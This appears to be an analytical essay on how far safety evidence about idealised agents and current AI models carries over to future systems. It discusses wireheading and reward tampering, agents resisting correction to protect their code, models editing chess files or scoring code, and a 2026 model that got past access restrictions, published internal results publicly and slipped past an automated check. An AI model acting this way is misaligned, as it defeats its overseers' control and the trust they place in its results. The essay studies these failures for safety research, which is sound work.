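Even in cybersecurity, proofs about code address only part of the danger. ARIA estimates that 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that work purely by sending data to a computer. That share excludes attacks that rely on deceiving people or tampering with suppliers, and a more capable AI could get better at both.

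## Idealised agents as stand-ins for future systems

A gate can block an AI system's unsafe outputs even if nobody knows how the system behaves. Some researchers instead try to predict how future systems will behave. They define an imaginary agent in exact mathematical terms, work out what it would do, and infer that a real system of the same general kind would do something similar. These idealised agents often have unlimited computing power, so nobody could build them, and the predictions are only as reliable as the inference from the imaginary agent to the real system.

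### Exploratory engineering

The engineer Eric Drexler used the term "exploratory engineering" for working out what unbuilt devices could do under known physical law. While an ordinary engineering design leads to a product, an exploratory one leads to an understanding of what people could manufacture in future, according to LessWrong's *Exploratory Engineering* (2010).

In 1959, the physicist Richard Feynman argued that all 24 volumes of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would fit on the head of a pin. The pages would have to shrink by a factor of 25,000 in each direction. The smallest dots in a finely printed picture would then be about 8 nanometres wide, or about 32 metal atoms across, which is enough to form a dot. Feynman could work this out without a machine that could write so small. In 2007, Israeli scientists printed the entire Hebrew Bible on an area smaller than a pinhead.

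Early work on spaceflight was similar. In 1903, 54 years before the first satellite, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for a rocket's gain in speed:

gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel / mass without fuel)

A low orbit requires about 7.9 km/s. If the exhaust leaves at 4 km/s, the rocket must weigh about 7.2 times as much with fuel as without it, so at least 86% of its launch mass must be fuel. This is true of any single-stage rocket with that exhaust speed, whatever its engine design, because the rocket equation follows from conservation of momentum.

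Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, extend the idea to AI. They write that formal methods and testing "lack foresight" because these apply only to particular existing systems. This is right about AI systems that nobody has designed, but too strong as a general claim, since engineers can prove things about a train control system or a reactor before anyone builds it. Muehlhauser and Hibbard propose to predict the dangerous behaviour of whole classes of future agents, such as all agents that maximise a reward, from their mathematical structure.

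Predictions about future AI systems are harder to justify than the examples from physics suggest. Feynman only had to show that tiny writing was possible, which takes one workable arrangement of atoms, whereas a prediction about a class of agents has to hold for every agent in it. Also, every rocket obeys the conservation of momentum, but no known law makes every future AI system a reward maximiser.

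### AIXI

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, the best-known idealised agent, in 2000. It acts in cycles. In cycle k, it takes an action aₖ, and its environment returns an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, such as +1 for winning a game of chess. AIXI doesn't know what its environment is, so it considers every computer program that could be producing what it has seen. A program q with a length of ℓ(q) bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), which means that each extra bit halves the weight. The weight of a possible history of m cycles is the total for all programs that fit it:

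w(history) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over every q that outputs o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ when given a₁ … aₘ

AIXI then chooses its next action by this rule, which Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes out in one line:

aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × w(history)

Each "max" picks the best action for one cycle, and the Σ after it sums over the observations and rewards that might come back. AIXI therefore takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it also acts optimally in every later cycle.

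Suppose only two programs fit AIXI's observations so far, one of 10 bits and one of 12 bits. The shorter one has four times the weight, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. Under the shorter program, a left button always gives a reward of 1 and a right button gives none. Under the longer program, the left button gives no reward and the right button gives 3. The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for pressing left and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for pressing right, so AIXI presses left. If it receives no reward, the shorter program no longer fits, and AIXI presses right from then on.

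As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI is optimal in that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. Another agent can still do better in a particular environment. The weights depend on the language the programs are written in, and a bad choice of weights can make AIXI perform very badly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions a choice that makes AIXI start out strongly believing that it will get zero reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary routine. It may then never depart from the routine and learn that the belief is false.

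No computer can run AIXI, because no algorithm can determine exactly which of infinitely many programs fit a history. Muehlhauser and Hibbard therefore limit exploratory engineering to computable variants of AIXI, which assume that the environment contains a finite amount of information. One approximation of AIXI learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

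### Agents that take over their own reward

In experiments in the 1950s, rats could press a lever to stimulate the reward circuitry in their brains through a wire, and they kept pressing it even when this meant not eating. AI researchers call the equivalent behaviour in an artificial agent wireheading. According to LessWrong (2020), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward signal instead of doing what its users were trying to train it to do.

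In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, made a more formal argument. They place a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of its environment. At each step, the agent can program the box to replace the observation and the reward that it is about to receive. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let P be the probability that the agent gives to the existence of such a box, and r̄ the average reward it would expect if the box existed but it didn't use it. The argument has four steps:

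1. If the agent uses the box, it gets a reward of 1 whenever the box exists, so its expected reward is at least P.
2. If it doesn't use the box, its expected reward is at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1. This generously assumes that it would get the full reward in every world without a box.
3. Using the box is therefore better once P > P × r̄ + 1 − P.
4. Solving for P gives P > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work will use the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists. If it expects 0.9, the threshold is 91%.

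Ring and Orseau apply similar reasoning to three other agents. An agent that has to reach a goal will use the box to produce observations that look like success, if that is quicker than succeeding. An agent whose goal is to predict its inputs correctly will use the box to make them predictable. But an agent whose goal is to learn as much as possible won't use the box all the time, because it can learn more from the real environment.

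They then let the environment change the agent's code. In a simplified case, the reward-maximising agent's best strategy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. Because the box delivers the full reward at every step, the agent can lose reward only if something changes its program. Such an agent would have a reason to resist people who want to correct it or switch it off.

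Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments", and they offer proofs only where they can. The results also depend on how one describes the agent's situation. Hutter guessed that AIXI in a robot's body would probably not hack its reward, since it might then die and collect little reward in the long run, but he cited Ring and Orseau for the opposite view. In their first model, the agent can't die, so it risks nothing by using the box.

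### Two proposed remedies

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) suggests that the agent should value the state of the world instead of what it observes. The agent infers a model of its environment, then uses that model to calculate a utility, a number for how good things are. Hibbard compares this to caring about his dogs. He believes they are happy in the kitchen even when he can't see them, and he would avoid delusions that stopped him from knowing how they were.

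In one of his examples, the environment has three hidden switches that change at each step by fixed rules, except that one of them goes wrong 1% of the time. The agent can observe two of the switches and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the position of the third. It can also overwrite its observations. While it watches the switches, it can always guess correctly, because the third copies the previous position of one it can see. If it overwrites its observations, the random errors build up unnoticed, and after 100 steps its guesses would be right only about 66% of the time. The agent's model therefore predicts a lower score if the agent deceives itself, so the agent leaves its observations unaltered.

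This works only because the environment is partly random. In a fully predictable environment, an agent with a correct model needs no further observations, so it loses nothing by blinding itself. The designers also have to describe what they value before the agent has learned its model, and the description has to match something in that model. Hibbard's example is a utility function that equals 1 when "John Smith is healthy", which requires the agent to recognise both John Smith and his health. His later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), adds that a learned model is always an approximation, and so is any utility calculated from it. Hibbard demonstrates his remedy in two small examples but does not prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

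Daniel Dewey proposed a different remedy in 2011. In Muehlhauser and Hibbard's summary, he argues that an agent that depends on people for its rewards will try to replace them with a machine that gives rewards more reliably. Dewey's alternative is a "value learner", which starts out unsure what it should value and learns this from evidence. The designers have to define what counts as evidence.

An agent that learns its goal from evidence needs a very good definition of what counts as evidence. Suppose a household robot treats its owner's requests as evidence of what the owner wants. Its expected score is 0.6 if the owner wants the house cleaned and 1 if the owner wants to be left alone. If it can talk the owner into saying "leave me alone", and the evidence rule accepts the statement, its expected score goes up. The designers would need a rule that gives no weight to statements the robot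 itself has brought about.

| Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| A reward maximiser takes over its input (Ring and Orseau) | The agent chooses actions by their expected reward, can alter its input at no cost, and is confident enough that it can |
| The same agent acts only to survive (Ring and Orseau) | The environment can change the agent's code, and the agent still receives true information about the environment |
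| A model-based agent leaves its input alone (Hibbard) | The environment is partly random, and the designers' description matches something in the learned model |
| A value learner satisfies preferences it didn't know at first (Dewey) | The designers can define what counts as evidence of those preferences |

### An agent inside its own world

The original AIXI cannot represent its own destruction. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who affects the game by pressing buttons but is not part of it. Nothing that happens in AIXI's environment can change how AIXI chooses actions, whereas a real AI system runs on a computer that somebody can unplug.

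The obvious repair is to let the agent predict its own actions the same way it predicts its observations. Wyeth and Hutter show that this can go wrong even in an environment that only repeats the agent's last action. If an adversary picks the actions, the agent may never become confident that the next observation will repeat its last action. Nobody knows whether this failure would occur if the agent chose its own actions. Rescaling the agent's probabilities so they add up to 1 removes the failure in all deterministic environments. Because such a small change in the definition reverses the result, one should be careful about applying the result to a machine that fits neither definition exactly.

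MIRI researchers found a more promising version, in which the agent and the other things in its environment belong to the same mathematical class. Wyeth and Hutter praise it but note that it still assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what it implies about a self-improving agent.

### Solving the problem for unlimited computing power first

Researchers at MIRI defended the use of such unrealistic agents as part of a method called unbounded analysis, in which researchers work out how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power before looking for a solution that a real computer could run. They argued that someone who cannot describe a program that would succeed even on an impossibly large computer does not yet understand what the task requires.

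Chess is the standard example. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He correctly concluded that a person was hidden inside, but he also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no move in chess follows necessarily from the last.

In 1950, Claude Shannon described a procedure that would play chess perfectly. A machine lists every way the game could continue to its end, and scores a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. It then works backwards, giving each position the highest score among the positions that can follow it if the machine is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is. The list is finite because the rules of chess end a game that goes on long enough without a capture or a pawn move. But Shannon estimated that there were about 10¹²⁰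 possible games, so no computer could finish the list. He then suggested a smaller search that estimates the value of unfinished games, for instance by counting pieces.

It took another 47 years and several new ideas for cutting down the search before IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Shannon's procedure refuted Poe and gave engineers something to approximate, but they couldn't use it to predict when a machine would win or what mistakes it would make. A perfect player never loses from a drawn position, but that guarantee didn't apply to Deep Blue, which lost a game to Kasparov in the same match.

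### Approving a successor

MIRI applied the method to an agent that has to approve a successor, such as an improved version of itself, and wants to be sure the successor will keep the same goals. With unlimited computing power, the first agent could simulate everything the successor will do. But an exact simulation requires the first agent to be larger than the successor, so an agent that relied on one could never approve a successor more capable than itself. The first agent therefore needs to know something general about the successor's behaviour without knowing each action.

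Suppose instead that the first agent believes only what it can prove from a set of axioms, T, and that its successor acts only when T proves the action is safe. To approve the successor, the first agent must prove from T that any action T proves to be safe is safe. A theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents this, because it implies that T can prove "if T proves X, then X is true" only for statements X that T already proves. The first agent would therefore have to prove separately that each of the successor's actions is safe. It can approve a successor that relies on weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

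The difficulty may come from the set-up, since a real AI system would probably reason with probabilities. In 2016, MIRI researchers published logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns to trust its own later probabilities. It is much too slow to use, and because it doesn't choose actions, it isn't an agent that can approve its successor.

### How unbounded analysis goes wrong

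The researchers who use this method have described several ways in which it fails:

- **The simplification removes the hard part.** Letting an agent simulate its successor exactly makes the problem easy, but it leaves out the problem of trusting something more capable than oneself. A warning sign is a paper that was too easy to write.
- **A symbol hides the hard part.** Someone could define a perfect chess program as one that picks the move with the greatest "ideal goodness", but nobody could write the program without knowing how to calculate ideal goodness.
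- **The model creates a problem of its own**, as the reliance on proof may have done in the case of successors.
- **Nobody can run the program**, so mistakes that a test would reveal can go unnoticed for years.

When researchers notice that they have simplified away the hard part, they are supposed to state exactly what they removed and require the next solution to handle it. This improves the theory but doesn't show that it applies to a real system.

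### From AIXI to a trained network

Drawing conclusions about a future AI system from AIXI requires assuming that the system will be enough like a reward maximiser. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a pessimistic variant of AIXI which, once it has learned to expect high rewards, avoids new situations that might bring low ones and sometimes hands control to a trusted mentor. The paper defends AIXI as a model of advanced AI on the grounds that large neural networks also tend to favour simple explanations. But AIXI has two parts, one that predicts and one that plans for the highest reward. A network's preference for simple explanations supports the comparison with the part that predicts, but it is little evidence about whether the network plans for reward.

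There is a good reason to doubt that a trained network does. The AI researcher Alex Turner pointed out in 2022 that in reinforcement learning, the reward changes the network but need not be something the network tries to get. In one common method, called REINFORCE, the change to the weights after each output is:

change in weights = α × (R − b) × (the direction that makes this output more likely)

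Here α is a small constant, R is the reward and b is the recent average reward. If an output's reward is above b, the network becomes more likely to produce that output again. The network may never receive R as an input, and after training there may be no R at all. Training also can't directly strengthen an output that the network never produces. Suppose a network has a one-in-a-billion chance of tampering with its reward in each of a million training runs. There is then a 99.9% chance that it never tampers and so is never rewarded for it. AIXI, by contrast, can predict from its model that tampering would increase its reward, without ever having tried it.

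The reply is that optimisation pushes towards such behaviour anyway. If a network happens to find a way to tamper with its reward, and tampering brings more reward than honest work, training makes tampering more likely each time it happens. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) proves a simple version of this claim. Suppose tampering is always possible and always gives the maximum reward of 1, while honest work gives at most r < 1 on average. Tampering now is then better than honest work by at least 1 − r, whatever happens in later steps. A sufficiently capable model might also find a way to tamper by working out how its training operates, as AIXI would.

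I think both sides are partly right. The theory gives a good reason to expect training to strengthen tampering wherever a system can discover it, but not to expect every trained system to seek control of its reward. How easily a system can discover tampering depends on the system and how people train it, details that the idealised agent was supposed to let us ignore.

### What observed reward hacking confirms

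Africa and Ting also tested their prediction on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews, did simple arithmetic and summarised news articles, with 500 rounds of training per experiment. In one condition, the reward was an outside score. In another, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward.

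When Llama's own grade was the reward for summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its true score stayed at about 0.05, compared with a true score of about 0.20 with outside scoring. The gap between grade and true score was 0.92, compared with 0.55 when the model graded itself but wasn't rewarded for the grade. On film reviews, the gap was only about 0.20. Mistral still scored 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can learn both to do a task and to exaggerate how well it did.

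The result confirms that reward can strengthen tampering while performance on the task suffers. But the models were asked for a number and rewarded for making it high, so they didn't have to discover a delusion box. The 0.55 gap should also be treated with some caution, because the true score measured how many words a summary shared with a reference summary, and a good summary in different words can score low.

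More capable models have found loopholes on their own. Africa and Ting define reward hacking as any exploitation of a badly designed reward, and wireheading as the narrower case in which the agent interferes with the measurement. Both occurred in 2025. Researchers told reasoning models to beat a strong chess program, and some edited the file that stored the board position. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that in one case OpenAI's model o3 was supposed to write faster code but looked up the answer that the scoring program had already calculated and interfered with the timing.

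These cases weaken the claim that only an imaginary agent would tamper with its score, but they don't show that the models were maximising reward in the way AIXI does. A model that had learned a habit of passing tests by any means would behave the same way without pursuing reward. To distinguish these explanations, one would need to see what a model does when passing the test and getting the reward require different actions, or when it can cheat in a way that training never rewarded.

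An experiment that Anthropic reported in November 2025 is closer to such a test. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to sabotage other work. When the researchers told the models during training that cheating was acceptable, the models still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Both sets of models were rewarded for the same cheating, so a theory that describes an agent only by its reward can't explain why they turned out differently.

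Separating a model's grades from its reward also might not be enough in future. Africa and Ting warn that a model that understands its situation could inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it. This would be closer to what Ring and Orseau predicted, because the model would be planning ahead, but Africa and Ting's experiment couldn't detect it.

### Why MIRI changed course

MIRI was the main institute behind this kind of theory. Muehlhauser ran it when he and Hibbard published their article. In a 2014 notice, *New paper*, MIRI promoted the article and the pair's hope that analysing agent designs would give people "some foresight". In 2017, MIRI began a new line of research alongside its earlier theory and published little of it. At the end of 2020, its leaders announced that this newer work had made too little progress and that they were looking for other strategies.

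In January 2024, MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. Its leaders had concluded that research on aligning AI with human interests was very unlikely to succeed before companies built AI more capable than people. They now wanted governments to agree to stop the development of such systems. Later that year, the team working on the theory of idealised agents left MIRI.

MIRI gave up on finishing the theory in time, but that doesn't mean its theorems were false. AI companies were also building large neural networks, whose inner workings don't obviously fit a theory of agents with explicit goals and unlimited computing power. MIRI's decision is fairly strong evidence against relying on this method for a safety guarantee in the near future, because its researchers had put the most work into the method.

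## What evidence about one system shows about its successor

A researcher who doubts that future AI will behave like an idealised agent can start from existing systems. Developers test these systems constantly, and if the next system resembles them, some of the findings should still hold. A successor system is a later system that people reason about using evidence from an earlier one. To do this, they need a reason to expect the two systems to be similar, and they need to know how much the earlier evidence proved.

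### Planning for AI built like today's

In 2016, the AI researcher Paul Christiano urged his colleagues to prepare for "prosaic" AI. He meant that developers might use known techniques, such as neural networks and reinforcement learning, to build AI that can do what people do, without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at more than 10%. Nobody knew how to make such a system pursue its owners' interests instead of some easily measured reward, and he thought researchers should start on that problem at once. This work is now called prosaic alignment.

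Christiano answered the objection that nobody can study a system without knowing its details. Suppose each possible design needs a completely different safety method, and the most likely design has a probability of 20%. Research on that design now has a 20% chance of being useful. Knowing the design in advance would raise this to 100%, making researchers at most five times as productive. In general, the gain is at most a factor of 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely design. This bound is reassuring only if p is fairly large. Under deep uncertainty, most of the probability may belong to designs that nobody has thought of, and p could be tiny.

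He also expected the work to be useful even if he was wrong about the design, because any future AI would probably share some techniques with present systems. Events have supported him so far. In 2017, Christiano and others published a method for training a system on people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better, and tried it on video games and simulated robots. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, appeared the same year, and developers later used the method to train transformers to follow instructions. The method worked on the new architecture, but the measurements from the early experiments didn't apply to it, since nobody could tell from a simulated robot how often a chatbot would give bad advice.

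Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a related method in 2022, which he called nearcasting. A nearcaster assumes that AI capable of greatly speeding up science and technology arrives in a world much like today's, and asks what people should do about it. In Karnofsky's nearcast, an imaginary company called Magma expects that it could build such a system within about a year. Magma trains AI by approving or disapproving of what the AI does on many kinds of task, and it can delay a release by 6 to 24 months for safety.

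Karnofsky defended nearcasting mainly by arguing that if powerful AI arrives soon, people will have little time to think, so thinking done in advance will be most valuable. People can also repeat the exercise every few years and see which conclusions change. He expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects later. He also doubted his own assumption that the world will still look like today's a year before such AI arrives, because it would then have to change faster than he thought likely. A nearcast is conditional, so it isn't refuted if the world develops differently, but it then offers little guidance.

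### Whether developers will keep building AI the same way

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, depends on similar assumptions, and it states and defends each one. The plan covers AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah, Irpan and colleagues find it plausible that such AI will exist by 2030, so they want safety measures that developers could add to their present methods at short notice.

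They therefore assume that developers will keep to the current paradigm of giving AI systems ever more computing power and data, relying on learning and search to turn these into abilities, and inventing algorithms that do so more efficiently.

Shah and colleagues point out that the computing power of the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024, whereas mobile phone adoption only doubled each year at its fastest. About every eight months, better algorithms also halved the computing power that a language model needed for a given result. Together, these trends multiplied effective computing power by about 11 a year. An analysis they cite found that none of electricity, chips, data or the minimum time for each training step would rule out a training run in 2030 with 10,000 times the computing power of GPT-4's. Shah and colleagues know of no rival approach that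 shows similar promise, and any rival would have to catch up with companies that have already bought the chips and hired the staff for the current approach.

The assumption would be false if progress slowed drastically before AI could cause severe harm, or if a different way of building AI replaced the current one. The paper's examples of a different way are computer emulations of human brains and systems that hardly learn from data. A slowdown would make much of the paper's research unnecessary, but it would also remove much of the danger. A new way of building AI would be worse because many of the paper's plans would no longer apply, and the paper says its whole approach would need rethinking.

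The evidence is good for a few years, which is all the paper claims. But the paper defines the paradigm broadly enough to include new architectures and agents that combine several models with other software. Such a broad class will probably include the next system, but it provides little basis for a proof or a forecast. The railway had the same problem when it assumed only that its future brakes would slow a train by "at least 1 m/s²".

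### Whether abilities grow smoothly

DeepMind's plan also depends on approximate continuity. Shah and colleagues assume that general abilities grow fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort. They don't assume smooth growth over calendar time, because AI systems could one day do the research themselves and multiply the effort within weeks. If progress is continuous in this sense, developers can prepare for the next few steps and correct their mistakes after each one, without needing safety measures that would work on arbitrarily capable AI. The commentary *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans* calls the continuity assumption "scary as all hell".

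The plan can cope with some surprises. A jump should not take a model from failing at a task to doing it reliably, jumps should be rare enough for developers to handle each one, and each should be limited to a narrow ability. Shah and colleagues give several kinds of evidence that things will go this way:

- Historians of technology have found some sudden leaps worth more than a century of earlier progress, but few considering how hard they looked.
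- Researchers can predict scores on broad tests fairly well. In one study, predictions for models with ten times the computing power were at most 20 percentage points off. Another predicted the average error rate on 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of the computing power.
- Scores on single tasks do sometimes jump. But a search of the literature turned up only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to above 90%, and the two that they describe both involved about ten times more computing power.

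Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the opposing case in 2022, arguing that a larger system can differ in kind from a smaller one. A little uranium does nothing special, but enough of it packed tightly starts a chain reaction. If 10,000 cars can cross a stretch of motorway in 15 minutes, 20,000 might need more than an hour.

One AI example is "grokking". After 1,000 steps of training, a small neural network could solve every mathematical puzzle it had trained on, but almost none that it hadn't seen. After about 100,000 steps it suddenly began to solve new puzzles, and by a million steps it could solve nearly all of them. Anyone who had stopped at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

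Steinhardt also noticed that such surprises seemed to be getting more frequent, with his four main examples dating to around 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021. If that pattern continues, we should expect trends to break more often. He admitted that his list might favour recent and striking cases. Despite these surprises, he thought that careful findings often hold for much larger systems.

The two sides partly disagree about measurement. Suppose a correct answer consists of ten tokens, and a model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is that probability to the power of ten:

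| Chance of getting each token right | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fully correct answer | 0.1% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

A model that improves steadily in the top row seems to leap in the bottom one. Shah and colleagues cite research that explains most reported leaps this way. They also note that the explanation is weak because researchers may work out which smooth measure to watch only after the leap has happened, and because users care about the whole answer. Similarly, a cyberattack that takes ten correct steps fails if any one of them is wrong.

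Even if Shah and colleagues' assumption is correct, it covers only a model's abilities. A safety record is mostly about behavior, and Steinhardt's examples include models that began to exploit flaws in their reward quite suddenly as they got bigger. The argument that narrow jumps in ability are tolerable also gets weaker as models become more capable, because it relies on the model lacking other abilities that a serious attack would require.

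### Extrapolating the length of tasks

If progress is smooth, people can try to predict what successors will be able to do. A popular measure is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task at which an AI system succeeds half the time. In early 2026, METR put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours.

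Suppose the horizon doubles every T days. After t days it will be:

horizon = 12 hours × 2^(t/T)

METR's data since 2024 gave a doubling time of 89 days, but its full series since 2019 gave 196 days. At the faster rate, 4.1 doublings in a year lead to about 200 hours by early 2027, or five 40-hour working weeks. At the slower rate, 1.9 doublings lead to about 44 hours, or just over one week. After two years, the two forecasts would be about 3,500 and 160 hours. Both trends come from METR's measurements, and the forecasts differ only because the data start in different years.

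METR has also warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The horizon grows from 12 hours to 16 in about 37 days on the faster trend and 81 days on the slower one. So after three months at most, nobody can reliably check either forecast for the rest of the year until someone builds longer tasks.

A forecast like this is still useful for planning. If a developer expects models that can work alone for one to five weeks, it can start writing week-long safety tests now. But a 50% success rate measures ability, and the formula doesn't predict what the model will do during those weeks.

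### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The probability that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e^(−np) when p is small. If p is 3/n, this is e⁻³, or about 5%. So after n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the system's failure rate is at most about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The limit of three failures per million miles for the self-driving car came from this rule. With 1,000 failure-free trials, the limit is 0.3%, and with 10,000 it is 0.03%.

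Testing works well for a spam filter but badly for anything that must almost never fail. Makers of passenger aircraft aim for at most about one failure per billion hours in systems whose failure would cause a crash. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) showed that testing can't establish such a rate for software. The tests would take about a billion hours, or some 114,000 years, and by the rule of three they would take three times as long to reach 95% confidence.

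Butler and Finelli also looked at ways to shorten the tests, such as reliability growth models, which extrapolate from earlier failures and repairs. Suppose a program first fails after one hour, and each repair doubles the time to the next failure. After thirty doublings, that time reaches a billion hours. But an engineer who wants to check that the pattern holds that far has to wait through the last few doublings, which make up nearly all of the time. Otherwise, the engineer has to trust the trend far beyond anything observed, as with the time horizon.

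Another possible shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program, so that if one version fails, another can still give the right result. As with redundant components, this helps a lot only if the versions fail independently. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, and showing by experiment that failures are independent at this level would again take far too much testing.

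Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini came to a similar conclusion in the same year, using Bayes' rule. Suppose we start out regarding every failure rate as equally plausible, and the system then runs for t hours without failing. The probability that it will survive another x hours is:

t / (t + x)

A system that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of running for a second year without failing. To expect an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, we would need to have already watched the system run for a billion hours without failing, or to have been nearly convinced it was that reliable before the tests began.

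AI developers can run many copies of a system at once, which aircraft makers can't. With 100,000 copies, a billion hours of operation takes about 14 months, but the developer would have to leave the model unchanged throughout, and the trials would have to resemble real use. If the developer replaces the model after a month, the copies will have run for 72 million hours. Even without a failure, that supports an upper limit on the failure rate of only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is 40 times the target of 10⁻⁹. A model that recognises when it is being tested could also behave better in tests than in use, and running more copies would not correct for that.

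### Passing a record on to a replacement

A new version of a system has no track record, so developers would like to rely on the old version's. Makers of mechanical parts have long argued this way. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this reasoning to software. It combines the old system's record with the assessor's confidence that the new system is an improvement, and draws the most pessimistic conclusion that fits both.

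Suppose an assessor is certain that a new system is more reliable than the old one. Assuming that the new system is only as good as the old one, and then taking its own tests into account, can make it look safer than it is, even though the assumption seems cautious.

For example, suppose an old system fails either once in 100 uses or once in 10,000, and its record leaves both equally likely. Its replacement fails half as often in the bad case, once in 200 uses, and equally often in the good case. The replacement then passes 300 tests without a failure:

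| | Using the old system's rates | Using the replacement's own rates |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in the bad case | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |
| Chance of passing 300 tests in the bad case | 4.9% | 22% |
| Chance of the bad case after passing | 4.8% | 19% |
| Expected failure rate after passing | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 990 |

The supposedly cautious assessor expects one failure in 1,700 uses, but the correct figure is one in 990. A mildly unreliable system is more likely to pass 300 tests than a very unreliable one, so passing them is weaker evidence against mild unreliability.

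In practice, nobody is certain that the replacement is better. Suppose we know that the old system fails at most once in 10,000 uses, and we are 90% confident that the new one is no worse. If we know nothing else, the worst case is a 10% chance that the new system fails every time, which makes its expected failure rate about 10%. If it then passes 300 tests, the worst-case expected failure rate falls to about one in 4,300, because a system that always failed would not have passed. Without the old record, if we initially considered every failure rate equally plausible, we would expect about one failure in 300 uses after the same tests.

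A good record can therefore make a short test of the replacement much more valuable. But nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet, so for an unbuilt successor we have only the 10%.

The 90% also needs a justification. An engineer who repairs three lines of an ordinary program can read them and check what else they affect. Training a new AI model can change every one of its weights, and nobody can read those changes to see what they affect. The same doubt arises if the system stays the same but its surroundings change. In a "proven in use" argument, engineers infer from a product's good service in one place that it will do well in another, and they have to show that the new conditions are no harder.

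### A model that worked for longer than its tests

Two cases from 2026 show how safety evidence about one system can fail to apply to its successor. In the first, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. While a limited group of staff used it under monitoring, it also misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured.

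Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they ran into an access restriction, but a later model often kept trying. In one case, it was supposed to share a result only inside the company, but after about an hour it found a gap in the restrictions and posted the result on a public website. In another, it got past an automated check through a series of steps that might each have looked acceptable.

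Longer runs make old test results less informative even if nothing else changes. Suppose earlier models had completed 1,000 one-hour tasks without an incident. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the risk of an incident is 0.3% per hour. If each hour carries the same independent risk, the limit for a 100-hour run is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰, or about 26%. The real situation was worse because the hours were not alike. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering their instructions in long runs, and a model that keeps trying can learn from each failed attempt.

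The safeguards' record also made them look more effective than they were. No earlier model had got through these restrictions on the task with the public website, but that was partly because those models gave up early. Such a record reflects both the model and its safeguards, so replacing the model can expose a weakness that was always there. The case also counts against the view that narrow jumps are harmless, since greater persistence is a fairly narrow change and it was enough to get through the restrictions.

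OpenAI paused access and wrote new evaluations based on the incidents. It trained the model to keep following its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole run and can stop it. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. This evidence is encouraging but thin. Thirty replays without a serious miss, for instance, would only support an upper limit of 10% on the rate of serious misses.

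DeepMind's plan depends on the developer finding a flaw at one step and repairing it before the next. This works as long as the first failures are small enough to survive.

### A new version that did worse

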